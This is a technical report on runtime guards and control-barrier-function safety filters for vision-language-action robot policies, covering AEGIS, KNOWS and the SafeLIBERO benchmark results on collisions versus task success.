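# Runtime monitors and action guards for learned robot policies: how they enforce safety constraints and what they cost in task success

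## What a runtime guard does between a learned policy and a robot

A runtime guard is software that sits between a learned robot policy and the controller that drives the robot's motors. It checks each action the policy outputs before the robot carries it out, and it can let the action through, change it, or stop the robot. Engineers add guards because a learned policy is not guaranteed to avoid unsafe actions. Such a policy imitates demonstrations, usually recorded by a person steering the robot by remote control. If nobody demonstrated how to reach around a wine glass, the robot may well hit the glass.

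Guards are appealing largely because they work without retraining the policy. But a correction that keeps the arm away from the glass can also keep it from finishing the task. Evaluating a guard therefore means measuring both how much harm it prevents and how many tasks it causes to fail.

### One control cycle

A robot's *policy* is the function that turns what the robot senses into what it does next. In this report, the policy is always a neural network that takes in camera images, the robot's joint readings and often an instruction in plain language. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a policy made by further training a pretrained vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, to output robot actions. Two VLAs that come up often in this field are π0.5, from Physical Intelligence, and GR00T, from Nvidia.

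*Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly typical set-up. The robot is a Franka Emika Panda, a seven-joint arm common in research labs, with one camera on its wrist and another viewing it from outside. The policy receives both images, the joint readings and an instruction, such as to close a drawer. It runs at 15 Hz and outputs a small displacement of the gripper and a gripper width. A low-level controller, running at 1,000 Hz, turns each displacement into motor commands. The guard sits at the *controller boundary*, the point where the policy's output passes to that controller. The *nominal action* is the policy's proposed action before any guard has modified it.

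Most current policies output an *action chunk*, a sequence of future actions, each time they are called. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a Stanford dissertation by Agia (2026), describes how the policy predicts *h* actions, the robot executes the first *k*, and the software then calls the policy again with a fresh observation.

An action-chunking transformer (ACT) outputs a whole chunk of actions in one pass through the network. A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and removes noise over several passes to produce a chunk, so the same scene can yield quite different chunks on different calls. A flow-matching policy also starts from random numbers, but it learns a direction from noise towards actions and follows it for a set number of steps. π0.5 uses flow matching, and its released version takes ten steps.

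### Half a second on an old picture

Chunks save computation, since one expensive call covers many actions. The price is that the robot spends most of its time acting on an old picture. The numbers in Agarwal (2026), *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, show how old. The policy there returns ten actions per call, and the robot executes 20 actions a second, while a hazard moves across the table at 50 mm/s:

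$$\frac{10 \text{ actions}}{20 \text{ actions/s}} = 0.5 \text{ s}, \qquad 0.5 \text{ s} \times 50 \text{ mm/s} = 25 \text{ mm}$$

Twenty-five millimetres is enough to turn a near miss into a collision. Agarwal measured 343 ms for an unoptimised π0.5 call on a laptop processor's integrated GPU, and the hazard moves another 17 mm in that time. If the robot waits for each chunk before moving, the image used to choose the tenth action is about 0.8 seconds old when that action starts, and the hazard has moved about 40 mm since the image was taken.

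A guard can run more often than the policy. Agarwal's filter compares each command with the arm's measured position just before the arm executes it, so the filter runs 20 times a second while the policy runs at most twice a second.

Because of that mismatch, a guard's corrections can leave the rest of a chunk out of date. Suppose a guard pushes the arm 2 mm sideways in each of the first five steps of a ten-step chunk to clear a glass. The policy computed the other five actions before the push. If actions are relative displacements, the arm runs the rest of the chunk 10 mm to one side of the intended path, and a grasp at the end closes 10 mm off. If actions are absolute positions, the next command moves the arm back towards the glass and the guard has to push again. In both cases, the policy receives no image of the displaced arm until the next call. By then the arm may be in an *out-of-distribution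 state*, a situation unlike those in the training data, where the policy's actions are less reliable.

### What a guard can do about a bad action

A *monitor* only evaluates the robot's behavior. Agia defines it as a function that, at each step, takes everything observed and done so far in an episode and returns "ok" or "failure". A *guard* is a monitor that can also change what the robot executes.

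Most of the time a good guard passes the action unchanged. When an action fails its check, the guard may modify it, usually by computing the closest action that satisfies the constraint. Such a guard is called a *safety filter*, and many safety filters express the constraint through a control barrier function, which limits how fast the robot may approach the edge of the safe region. A guard may also keep the path but slow or stop the robot. It may reject the action chunk and request another, which makes most sense with diffusion and flow-matching policies because sampling them again can produce different actions. Or it may hand control to a recovery routine or a person. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) ranks handing over to a person as the response that preserves the least autonomy but is the most reliable once the robot should no longer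 continue alone.

*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) gives a similar list: authorize, modify, block, fall back and escalate. The review was written by the head of a company, STATE16, and argues for a separate authorization layer on every robot, so this report uses its terms without adopting its argument. A *fallback* is whatever the guard does when it finds no acceptable action, and published guards differ sharply on it. In the filter from *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the fallback is an emergency stop. In Agarwal's implementation, when the optimisation has no solution, the software logs the event and the robot executes the policy's nominal action, so the guard lets the original command through when the constraints are hardest to meet.

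The basic idea predates robot learning. Control engineers call it *run-time assurance*, and its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, dates from the 1990s. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes four parts: a high-performance controller that is not fully verified, a monitor that watches for imminent violations, a simple verified backup controller, and a switch between the two controllers. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the requirement for a verified backup with checks during operation. The scheme is harder to apply to robot manipulation, because it is not obvious what a simple, trusted controller should do when an arm is holding a full cup over a cluttered table.

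### What a guard has to know

A collision guard needs the position of each hazard in metres, in the same coordinates as the arm, whereas a policy can finish a task without any explicit record of where things are. Agarwal's system locates the hazard at the start of an episode. A vision-language model names it, a detector finds it in the camera images, and the software fits an ellipsoid around the points from the depth readings.

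The guard also needs the shape of the robot. A guard that models only the gripper does nothing to stop the forearm from knocking a glass off the table. Agarwal therefore covers the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids, but leaves out the elbow and upper arm. *WBAG* (2026) adds any object the robot has picked up to its model of the robot's body, because a long object can hit things too. The same system must know each object's role in the task. It has to exclude the object to grasp, the place to put it and the surface underneath from its list of obstacles, or it would block the grasp the task requires.

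Timing matters as well. Or works through a warehouse robot that needs the distance

$$d_{\text{stop}} = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} + d_{\text{margin}}$$

to come to rest, where *v* is its speed, *τ* the delay between sensing and braking, and *a* the braking deceleration. At 1.2 m/s, with a delay of 0.25 s, braking at 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 m, the three terms are 0.30, 0.45 and 0.20 m, or 0.95 m in all. If something blocks the camera's view and only 0.8 m of the aisle is reliably clear, the guard should refuse the command, however sensible the route looks.

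Other rules have nothing to do with the robot's path. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scores simulated robots against limits such as 200 newtons of contact force, 15 degrees of tilt for an object in transit and 5 mm of movement for a bystander object. The tilt limit can't apply when the task is to slide a bottle into a wine rack. The benchmark uses these limits to score robots after the fact, but a guard that enforced them live would need the same numbers and exceptions.

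### Measuring a guard

Researchers run a robot through many episodes and record two things about each: whether it completed the task, and whether it broke a constraint. Write *S* = 1 for a completed task and *V* = 1 for a violation. Over *N* episodes,

$$\text{task success} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i, \qquad \text{safe success} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i(1-V_i), \qquad \text{safe failure} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (1-S_i)(1-V_i)$$

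Task success counts every episode in which the robot completes the task, even if it violates a safety constraint along the way, while safe success counts only completions without a violation. A safe failure is an episode in which the robot does not finish the task but causes no harm.

The *collision rate* is the average of *V* when the constraint is "do not hit things". The definition of a hit varies, so the same video could count as a collision in one paper and not in another. Park and colleagues count any contact with an object other than the target, whereas Fan and colleagues' bystander rule allows a touch that moves the object less than 5 mm.

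The *intervention rate* is the share of control steps in which the guard changed or stopped the nominal action. Kim and colleagues write it, in essence, as

$$\rho_{\text{int}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \mathbb{1}[m_{i,t}=1]$$

where *T* is the number of steps in an episode and *m* = 1 marks a step with an intervention. Some papers report the share of episodes with at least one intervention, which is never lower and often much higher. A high rate can be a warning sign. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) compares two ways of responding on a block-stacking task. Choosing the safe candidate nearest to the policy's own action gave an intervention rate of 31.57% and a success rate of 52%. Handing each bad step to a separate safety controller gave an intervention rate of 48.62% and a success rate of 33%, though the robot more often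 kept the blocks in the correct order (86% against 80%).

For monitors that predict failure there is also the *false-alarm rate*, the share of episodes that would have succeeded in which the monitor nevertheless raised an alarm:

$$\text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

Here *FP* is the number of successful episodes with an alarm and *TN* is the number without one. In Agia's scoring, a successful episode counts as a false positive if there is an alarm at any step. To measure this rate, researchers have to let the robot continue after an alarm, because otherwise they can't tell whether it would have succeeded. In use, every false alarm that stops the robot prevents it from finishing a task it would have completed.

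An invented example shows why one number is not enough. Suppose a robot runs 100 episodes without a guard and 100 with one:

| Outcome | Without guard | With guard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed, no collision (safe success) | 15 | 45 |
| Completed, with a collision | 45 | 15 |
| Not completed, no collision (safe failure) | 10 | 35 |
| Not completed, with a collision | 30 | 5 |
| **Task success** | **60** | **60** |
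| **Collision rate** | **75** | **20** |

Safe success tripled with the guard while task success stayed the same, so task success alone does not show the guard's effect. Equal task success also does not prove that the guard caused no failures. It may have made ten episodes fail and prevented ten other failures in which the arm would have jammed against an obstacle.

Park and colleagues tested π0.5 on SafeLIBERO, a simulated set of tabletop tasks with added obstacles. On one group of tasks, a simple collision filter raised task success only from 67.5% to 69.0%, but it raised success without a collision from 13.5% to 61.0% and cut the collision rate from 86.5% to 26.0%. The unfiltered figures also imply that every failed episode involved a collision.

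Huang and colleagues put an obstacle in the way of a real arm and had π0.5 try to close a drawer, 20 times with a filter and 20 times without. The filter reduced the number of runs in which the arm hit the obstacle from 20 to none, but it also reduced the number in which the arm closed the drawer from nine to one. This filter and the one in simulation both follow the design of the same guard, AEGIS, but the simulated one took the obstacle's position from the simulator, while the one on the real arm had to estimate it from a camera. Huang and colleagues attribute the lost successes to the filter's corrections, which moved the arm into states that the demonstrations barely covered.

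### Why task success does not measure safety

Robot benchmarks usually check the end state, such as whether a can is on a plate. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks built to find out what that check misses. In one, the robot is told to move a coffee can onto a plate while a bottle rests on the can. If the robot simply picks up the can, the bottle falls, but the usual check still records a success. The hazard is present at the start in 27 tasks, arises during the motion in 40, and is left behind at the end in 30. Four policies, including π0.5 and GR00T, ran each task 30 times per version of the instruction.

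With the plain instruction, the policies completed 33.74% of the episodes but only 9.84% safely, so **70.84% of the successful episodes broke the task's safety requirement.** The automatic scoring looks sound. When it was compared with human judgments of 240 videos, reviewers confirmed 95.81% of the violations it flagged, and it caught 98.77% of the violations they saw.

Every task in that set has a direct but unsafe solution, so the figure is not an estimate for everyday use. The gap is smaller on existing benchmark tasks, but it is still there. Fan and colleagues scored 18 policies on LIBERO, a standard set of tabletop tasks, and the 15 that exceeded 90% task success broke a safety rule in 18 to 28% of their episodes. On a set of kitchen tasks, each policy broke a rule in 38 to 56% of its successful episodes. A more successful policy is not always safer. One version of GR00T beat OpenVLA,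 an older model, by 24.8 points on task success but had fewer violation-free episodes, 72.0% against 77.4%.

A low violation rate can make a policy look safer than it is. Luo and colleagues warn that a policy may get one by rarely acting. GR00T had the lowest rate of end-state violations in their test (39.33%), but it completed only 10.62% of its tasks, so it may seldom have reached the stage where those violations happen. Similarly, a guard that never let the arm move would get a perfect score on collisions.

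Luo and colleagues found that telling a policy in plain language to be careful did little to make it safer. Adding "Complete the task safely and avoid causing unnecessary hazards" left task success at 33.68% and lowered the unsafe share of successes only to 69.98%. A more detailed prompt named the hazard, for example by telling the robot not to move a can until a bottle was out of the way. With that prompt, task success fell to 22.02% and safe success to 5.91%, and 73.16% of the remaining successes were unsafe. Violations remaining at the end fell from 52.11% to 45.72%, but violations during the motion rose from 67.92% to 77.94%.

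A guard enforces its constraint however the policy interprets the instruction, but it enforces only that constraint. The gripper is supposed to touch the coffee can, so a guard that checks the arm's distance from the obstacles could allow every step of that motion even though the bottle falls.

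## AEGIS: a collision barrier added to a vision-language-action model

AEGIS (Action Execution Guarded by Invariant Safety) keeps a robot's gripper away from one obstacle by checking only the distance between them. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *VLSA* together with SafeLIBERO, a benchmark that Park and colleagues and several other groups later used to test their own filters. Hu and colleagues present AEGIS as the first system to add a control barrier function to a VLA. Many later guards reuse its parts, so this section explains its mathematics in detail.

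### From a camera image to an ellipsoid

AEGIS looks for obstacles once, at the start of an episode. A vision-language model, GLM-4.5V, receives the task instruction and an image of the scene, and is prompted to name the single most critical obstacle that is not part of the robot. Its answer may contain only a name with a colour and a type, such as "red milk carton". A second network, Grounding DINO, finds candidate boxes in the image that match this phrase, and AEGIS keeps the one with the highest confidence.

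The software uses depth readings to project the pixels inside the box into three dimensions, then merges them with points from a second depth sensor that views the scene from behind. It removes points outside the workspace, discards the 20% farthest from the centre of the cloud, and keeps the largest remaining cluster. Then it fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses this cluster. Another ellipsoid, with semi-axes of 6, 12 and 11 cm, represents the gripper and moves with it.

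Asking the vision-language model to name obstacles keeps the filter from treating the object the robot should pick up as one. But an object the model doesn't name gets no ellipsoid, so the filter won't stop the robot from hitting it.

This stage is also slow. Agarwal timed a similar one on a laptop processor. Naming the hazard took 1.15 seconds and finding it in two camera views took another 0.46 seconds, compared with 0.05 seconds for a control step. Park and colleagues say this is why filters of this type run the stage only once. If the obstacle moves later, the ellipsoid stays where it was.

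### The barrier condition

From here on, AEGIS works only with the two ellipsoids. Take a direction *n*, a vector of length one pointing roughly from the gripper to the obstacle. The gap between the ellipsoids is

$$h = \max_{n}\Big[\, n^\top (p_{\text{ob}} - p_{\text{ef}}) - s_{\text{ob}}(n) - s_{\text{ef}}(n) \Big]$$

where the two *p* are the centres of the obstacle's and the gripper's ellipsoids, and *s*(*n*) is how far each ellipsoid reaches from its centre along *n*. Suppose the centres are 18 cm apart, the gripper's ellipsoid reaches 12 cm towards the obstacle, and the obstacle is a ball with a radius of 4 cm. Then *h* = 18 − 12 − 4 = 2 cm. A positive *h* means that a flat sheet would fit between the two shapes, and a negative *h* means that they overlap.

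The *safe set* is the set of all states *x* with *h*(*x*) ≥ 0. To keep the robot inside it, AEGIS requires every action to satisfy

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha(h)$$

Here α is a function that increases with *h* and equals zero at *h* = 0. When the arm approaches the obstacle, *dh/dt* is negative. The condition limits the speed of this approach, and the limit falls to zero as the gap closes. If *h* is negative, the condition requires the arm to back away.

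A function *h* is a *control barrier function* if, in every state, the robot has at least one command that satisfies the condition. If the obstacle doesn't move, standing still makes *dh/dt* = 0, which satisfies the condition whenever *h* is not negative.

AEGIS uses the simplest choice, α(*h*) = α*h* with a constant α. Integrating the condition then gives

$$h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$$

so a gap that starts positive stays positive. This property is called *forward invariance*: a set of states is forward invariant if a system that starts in the set never leaves it.

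Many actions satisfy the condition, and AEGIS picks the one closest to the nominal action by solving

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{u} \|u - u_{\text{vla}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha(h)$$

This is a *quadratic program*, an optimization problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. The constraint is linear because AEGIS models the gripper's velocity as proportional to the command. A solver finds the answer in well under a millisecond. If the nominal action already satisfies the condition, AEGIS leaves it unchanged.

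### A worked example in one dimension

In the paper's simulations a command *u* moves the gripper at 0.2*u* metres per second, α is 10 per second, and the control loop runs at 20 Hz. Let commands range from −1 to 1, and put the obstacle straight ahead at a gap of *h* metres. Moving forward shrinks the gap at 0.2*u*, so the condition becomes

$$-0.2u \ge -10h, \qquad\text{or}\qquad 0.2u \le 10h$$

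In one control step of 0.05 seconds, the arm moves at most 10*h* × 0.05 = *h*/2, so the gap shrinks by at most half.

| Gap | Highest permitted speed | Smallest gap one step later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 cm | 0.2 m/s (full speed, no correction) | 3 cm |
| 2 cm | 0.2 m/s (full speed, only just allowed) | 1 cm |
| 1 cm | 0.1 m/s | 0.5 cm |
| 0.5 cm | 0.05 m/s | 0.25 cm |

After ten halvings, which take half a second, a gap of 2 cm has shrunk to 0.02 mm. On paper it never reaches zero.

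English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, write the condition directly for discrete steps:

$$h_{k+1} \ge (1-\gamma)\,h_k$$

AEGIS's values correspond to γ = α × 0.05 = 0.5 in this example. English and colleagues chose γ = 0.9 for their own filter, so the gap can shrink to a tenth of its size in one step.

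The discrete form also links α to the control rate. At 20 Hz, an α of 20 per second would let the arm close the whole gap in one step. With a higher α, the arm could enter the obstacle between two checks even though its command satisfied the continuous condition at each check.

In more than one dimension, the filter limits only the part of the motion that points at the obstacle. Suppose the gap is 1 cm and the policy commands 0.8 forward and 0.6 sideways. The closest permitted command is 0.5 forward and 0.6 sideways, so the gripper slides past. If the policy instead commands 1.0 straight ahead, the filter returns 0.5, then 0.25, and the arm comes to rest in front of the obstacle. It stays there as long as the policy keeps commanding forward motion, which is known as *deadlock*.

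English and colleagues criticise such filters for constraining only the next state, which makes their corrections late and sharp. In the example above, the filter first corrects a full-speed approach at 2 cm, a tenth of a second before contact.

### Results on SafeLIBERO

Hu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO because the arm in the original LIBERO tasks rarely comes near objects that aren't part of the task. SafeLIBERO uses 16 tasks, four from each of four LIBERO suites. The Spatial suite varies the layout, the Object suite varies the object to carry, the Goal suite varies the desired result, and the Long suite chains several actions together. Each task has two versions. Level I puts an everyday object close to the target, and Level II puts it across the arm's path. This gives 32 scenarios with 50 randomised episodes each, or 1,600 episodes in total.

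The robot has 300 steps (15 seconds) to finish, or 550 steps in the Long suite. A collision doesn't end the episode. According to Agarwal, the released code records a collision once the obstacle's shifts along the three axes add up to more than 1 mm.

The main test used the policy π0.5, with a gripper that could move but not rotate. Hu and colleagues chose this restriction because the robot does most of the tasks from above. AEGIS raised the share of episodes without a collision from 18.69% to 77.85% and task success from 50.88% to 68.13%. The average episode shortened from 278 steps to 262. Excluding the initial search for the obstacle, the filter took 0.356 ms per step on a desktop graphics card, about one forty-seventh of the time the policy needed.

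The paper doesn't report how many episodes were both successful and free of collisions, but the success and collision-avoidance rates put bounds on that share. With the guard, it was at least 77.85 + 68.13 − 100 ≈ 46%. Without the guard, it was at most 18.69%.

### Why a guard can raise task success

Restricting the policy makes it succeed more often because, according to Hu and colleagues, a collision often spoils the task. The arm knocks over an obstacle, which then hides or blocks the target, and the policy can't recover. The arm can also get stuck against the obstacle until time runs out.

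The results fit this. An obstacle should do more damage when it falls next to the target (Level I) than halfway along the path (Level II). English and colleagues split the AEGIS results by level and list a larger gain in task success at Level I (46.0% to 68.8%) than at Level II (55.8% to 67.5%). Two Level I scenarios account for 29% of the gain across the benchmark. When the robot had to put a milk carton in a basket, the unguarded policy hit the obstacle in every episode and never succeeded, while the guarded policy succeeded in 74% of episodes. With a box of chocolate pudding, success rose from 6% to 92%.

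In the pudding task, the guarded robot still disturbed the obstacle in 68% of episodes, so in at least 60% of all episodes it both disturbed the obstacle and finished the task. A nudge of a few millimetres counts as a collision but probably leaves the target within reach. Agarwal reports consistent results for a filter that extends AEGIS to more of the arm. In episodes with a collision, the median shift of the obstacle was 147.7 mm without the filter and 32.5 mm with it. A barrier therefore also makes collisions milder, which a yes-or-no collision rate doesn't measure.

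Task success fell in five of the 32 scenarios, three of them in the Long suite. The largest drop, from 62% to 48%, was in a Spatial task where the robot had to lift a bowl off a ramekin.

### Independent tests of AEGIS

Agarwal ran the released AEGIS code on all 1,600 static episodes. The collision rate fell from 83.44% to 30.75%, close to the original result. Task success rose from 60.00% to 64.88%, a gain of about five percentage points, compared with 17 in the original test.

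The set-ups differed in at least two ways. Agarwal used another vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, to name the obstacle, and the policy commanded rotation as well as movement. The rotation probably matters more, because Hu and colleagues themselves found a smaller gain in a second test that allowed it. *WBAG* provides one more comparison, in which the simulator supplied the obstacle's name and a collision was any shift of more than 1 cm in an object outside the task.

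| Test | Collisions, without → with AEGIS (%) | Task success, without → with AEGIS (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hu and colleagues, no rotation | 81.31 → 22.15 | 50.88 → 68.13 |
| Hu and colleagues, with rotation | 82.9 → 31.1 | 57.8 → 67.5 |
| Agarwal | 83.44 → 30.75 | 60.00 → 64.88 |
| *WBAG* | 79 → 29 | 59 → 62 |

The re-run agrees with the paper's full-motion test to within three points on every figure. Task success with the guard is similar in all four rows, between 62% and 68%. Success without the guard varies more. It is lowest when the policy can't rotate the gripper, so the guard raises it most in that case. For an arm that moves normally, a gain of three to ten points is a better estimate than 17.

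In the re-run, the robot did not always finish the task when AEGIS prevented a collision. Safe success rose from 15.06% to 49.75% of episodes with the guard on, but safe failures, in which the robot avoided the obstacle without finishing the task, also rose from 1.5% to 19.5%.

Success fell most on long tasks. With rotation allowed, success in the Long suite fell from 54.3% to 46.3% in Hu and colleagues' test, and from about 56% to 34% in *WBAG*. Hu and colleagues suggest that the filter pushes the arm into positions, such as unusual heights, that the training data barely covered. Huang and colleagues give the same reason for the failures in their drawer test on a real arm.

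All of these tests used π0.5, which collides in about four episodes out of five. A more careful policy has less to gain. *SafeDojo* (2026) added AEGIS to a version of another VLA, OpenVLA-OFT, that had already been fine-tuned on collision-free demonstrations from SafeLIBERO:

| | Task success, without → with AEGIS (%) | Safe success, without → with AEGIS (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Level I | 52.12 → 32.38 | 39.00 → 28.50 |
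| Level II | 52.12 → 33.13 | 43.38 → 30.50 |

Here the guard lowered even the rate of safe successes, the measure that should favour it. It removed most of the unsafe successes (from 13.12% of episodes to 3.88% at Level I), but it removed even more safe ones. A likely reason is that the policy had learned its own way around the obstacles and the guard's corrections pushed it off that path, though *SafeDojo* doesn't test this directly.

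*DetAug* (2026) reports a similar pattern with a policy that reads object positions directly from the simulator. AEGIS avoided most collisions, but task success was low, and episodes often timed out because the policy found no feasible path.

So AEGIS is not a free addition to every policy. It helps most when the policy collides often and those collisions ruin the task.

### A guarantee on the model and a guarantee on the robot

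Hu and colleagues prove that under AEGIS the gripper never hits the obstacle, assuming that the scene is assessed accurately, the depth points are filtered precisely, and the ellipsoids completely enclose the obstacle and the gripper. The proof also requires that the gripper start clear of the obstacle and move as the model predicts.

The safety argument has two steps. First, the barrier condition keeps *h* from going negative, so the ellipsoids never overlap. Second, the real gripper and obstacle lie inside their ellipsoids, so they never touch. The first step follows from the equations whatever is on the table, but the second depends on the cameras and the software that processes their images.

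Hu and colleagues plot *h* as the arm approaches an obstacle, and it stays above zero throughout. This shows that the solver enforces the condition. They also take it as evidence that the filter turns perception into physical safety, but the software computes *h* from the estimated shapes, so *h* could stay above zero even if the ellipsoid sat 5 cm to the left of the real obstacle. In the same set of simulations, 22.15% of episodes still had a collision.

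Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions mainly to perception errors. The system may name the wrong object, put it in the wrong place, or filter the depth points so aggressively that the obstacle comes out too small. This last error is partly built into the design, because the software discards the outermost fifth of the points before fitting an ellipsoid around all the rest. The discarded points could include a bottle's neck or a mug's handle. Hu and colleagues also note that parts of the arm that have no ellipsoid sometimes hit things.

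Other groups have measured some of these causes, and perception looks less important than that account suggests:

- **Wrong names.** In Agarwal's extended filter, a plausible but wrong name made the filter guard the wrong object in only six of 624 episodes.
- **Wrong positions.** On the static benchmark, Agarwal found a median error of 20.8 mm in the centre of the fitted ellipsoid. That is as large as the gap at which AEGIS first slows a full-speed approach. Yet shifting the ellipsoid by 25 mm on purpose cost only 8% of the reduction in collisions, perhaps because the ellipsoids are roomier than the objects inside them.
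- **A better vision network.** *WBAG* replaced Grounding DINO with a newer network, SAM 3, and left the rest of AEGIS alone. The share of episodes with no disturbed object rose only from 70.87% to 72.94%.
- **Perfect identification.** The copy of AEGIS that Park and colleagues tested took the obstacle's outline from the simulator. Across the eight combinations of suite and level with static obstacles, the robot still had collisions in 4% to 36% of episodes, or 21% on average. Their count includes contact with objects the filter wasn't guarding.

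Agarwal tested coverage most directly, using the static benchmark. When the filter received the obstacle's exact shape and position but guarded only the gripper, collisions occurred in 21.94% of episodes, compared with 83.44% without a filter. Guarding the wrist and forearm as well reduced the rate to 14.44%. Part of the risk left by the gripper-only filter therefore comes from unguarded parts of the robot, and better cameras won't remove it.

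Even with exact shapes and more of the arm covered, some collisions remain. One possible cause is that AEGIS models the gripper as reaching its commanded velocity at once, whereas a real arm takes time to slow down. The factor of 0.2 is also an approximation. *WBAG* filters the same policy on the same benchmark, and its constants imply about 0.14 m/s for a full command. Overestimating the speed makes the filter cautious, but underestimating it lets the arm get closer to obstacles than the equations allow.

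*WBAG* illustrates three ways AEGIS fails. In one, the gripper picks up an object that the filter has no constraint for. In another, an upper link of the arm strikes an obstacle while the gripper stays clear. In the third, an object the robot is holding hits the obstacle. AEGIS has a hand-made fix for the third case, which lengthens one semi-axis of the gripper's ellipsoid from 11 to 20 cm for orange juice, milk and alphabet soup. This protects a carton that hangs the way the programmer expected, but not one that has tilted in the grip. In all three cases *h* can stay positive during the collision, so a log of *h* doesn't show whether the robot hit anything.

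## Guards that follow moving hazards: KNOWS and the multi-link shield

AEGIS locates its obstacle once, before the arm starts to move, and Hu and colleagues left fast-moving obstacles to future work. But on a real table, people reach in, bottles roll, and the robot pushes things aside. Two guards from 2026 keep updating the obstacle estimate. KNOWS, from Park and colleagues, tracks every object on the table and uses the policy's internals to identify which one the robot is about to touch. The multi-link shield, from Agarwal, tracks a single hazard with an image-processing method that needs little computation, and it guards more of the arm.

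### An ellipsoid around an empty spot

If an obstacle moves after a guard has fitted an ellipsoid to it, the guard no longer protects the real object and keeps steering the arm around a place where there is nothing to hit. Agarwal ran AEGIS on the same scenes with a hazard that stays put and with one that slides 150 mm and stops:

| Hazard | Collisions, without → with AEGIS (%) | Task success (%) | Safe success (%) |
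| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stays put | 83.49 → 22.76 | 53.53 → 62.98 | 14.74 → 51.60 |
| Slides 150 mm | 53.04 → 40.22 | 65.38 → 53.69 | 39.58 → 37.50 |

The unguarded policy does better when the hazard slides, probably because the hazard often leaves the arm's path. In this case, AEGIS prevents far fewer collisions and lowers task success by almost 12 points. Even safe success is slightly lower than with no guard.

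Park and colleagues found the same with their copy of AEGIS, which keeps its ellipsoid fixed. In the Goal suite with moving obstacles, the robot collided in 90.0% of episodes without AEGIS and 90.5% with it. Covering more of the robot doesn't solve the problem either. *WBAG* models the whole arm and any object in its grip, but it reconstructs the scene only once per episode.

Agarwal tested rerunning the detector periodically to track a hazard that slides 300 mm, but the collision rate barely changed (30.13%, against 30.29% with an estimate frozen at the start). To avoid locking on to the wrong object, the software accepted a new fit only within 50 mm of the last accepted position, so it also rejected correct fits after the hazard had moved further than that. It accepted at least one update in only 184 of 624 episodes. When the hazard stayed still, refitting worsened the result by 8.81 points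 because the ellipsoid changed shape from one fit to the next. KNOWS and the multi-link shield both keep the ellipsoid's original shape and move only its centre.

### KNOWS: reading the target from the policy

At the start of an episode, a segmentation network outlines every movable object in the camera images, and KNOWS fits an ellipsoid to each. The network outlines the objects again at every control step, and KNOWS moves the ellipsoids to match. When the arm hides an object, the object's ellipsoid stays at the last known position.

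KNOWS tracks everything, so it doesn't need a vision-language model to pick out the dangerous object. But it still needs information about which object the robot is supposed to touch, so that it can leave that one out.

Park and colleagues extracted this information from π0.5. The policy is a transformer, a network that splits its input into small units called tokens, and each patch of a camera image becomes one token. In every layer, several *attention heads* compute weights for how strongly each token draws on the others. For the tokens that produce actions, the weights on the image patches form a rough map of which parts of the image the head is using. Most heads give no useful map, so Park and colleagues searched for one that does. They ran four episodes, one per task in the Spatial suite at Level I, and measured how much attention fell on the object to pick up and later on the place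 to put it. Head 3 in layer 12 scored highest, and they used it for all suites.

For each object *i*, KNOWS adds up the attention *m* on it over a window of recent frames and divides by the image area *a* it covers:

$$d_i = \frac{\sum_t m_{i,t}}{\sum_t a_{i,t}}$$

Without the division, a large plate could score highest just because it covers more patches. If the highest density exceeds the second highest by a set margin, KNOWS takes that object as the target and stops treating it as an obstacle. Otherwise, every object remains an obstacle, including the one the robot needs, until the signal becomes clearer. The attention map changes only when the policy runs, once every eight actions, but the object positions change at every step.

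From there KNOWS works much like AEGIS, with one barrier constraint per obstacle. It guards only the gripper.

### KNOWS by difficulty level

Park and colleagues added a Level III to SafeLIBERO, in which an obstacle moves along a straight line for 1.5 seconds and then stops. A full episode lasts at least 15 seconds, so the test is mostly about noticing that an obstacle has a new position, and much less about dodging something that keeps moving. These are averages over the four suites, with 200 episodes per suite and level:

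| Level | Filter | Collisions (%) | Task success (%) | Safe success (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I (still, near the target) | none | 87.6 | 55.0 | 11.5 |
| | fixed ellipsoid | 17.8 | 73.0 | 63.1 |
| | KNOWS | 23.6 | 67.5 | 59.9 |
| II (still, in the path) | none | 77.0 | 57.8 | 20.0 |
| | fixed ellipsoid | 23.9 | 67.8 | 55.6 |
| | KNOWS | 31.3 | 71.1 | 53.8 |
| III (moving) | none | 76.3 | 69.4 | 21.4 |
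| | fixed ellipsoid | 70.8 | 63.5 | 25.5 |
| | KNOWS | 26.9 | 69.1 | 55.8 |

When obstacles stay still, KNOWS does slightly worse than the fixed ellipsoid filter, with more collisions in seven of the eight combinations of suite and level. This is expected, since the fixed filter gets the obstacle's identity and outline from the simulator, while KNOWS works from images. When obstacles move, KNOWS has a collision rate 44 percentage points lower than the fixed filter's and more than twice its safe success rate.

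Average task success at Level III is almost the same with KNOWS as with no filter, but the suites differ a great deal:

| Level III suite | Collisions, none → KNOWS (%) | Task success (%) | Safe success (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spatial | 84.5 → 29.0 | 86.5 → 66.5 | 14.5 → 54.5 |
| Object | 48.5 → 14.0 | 48.5 → 78.5 | 44.0 → 70.5 |
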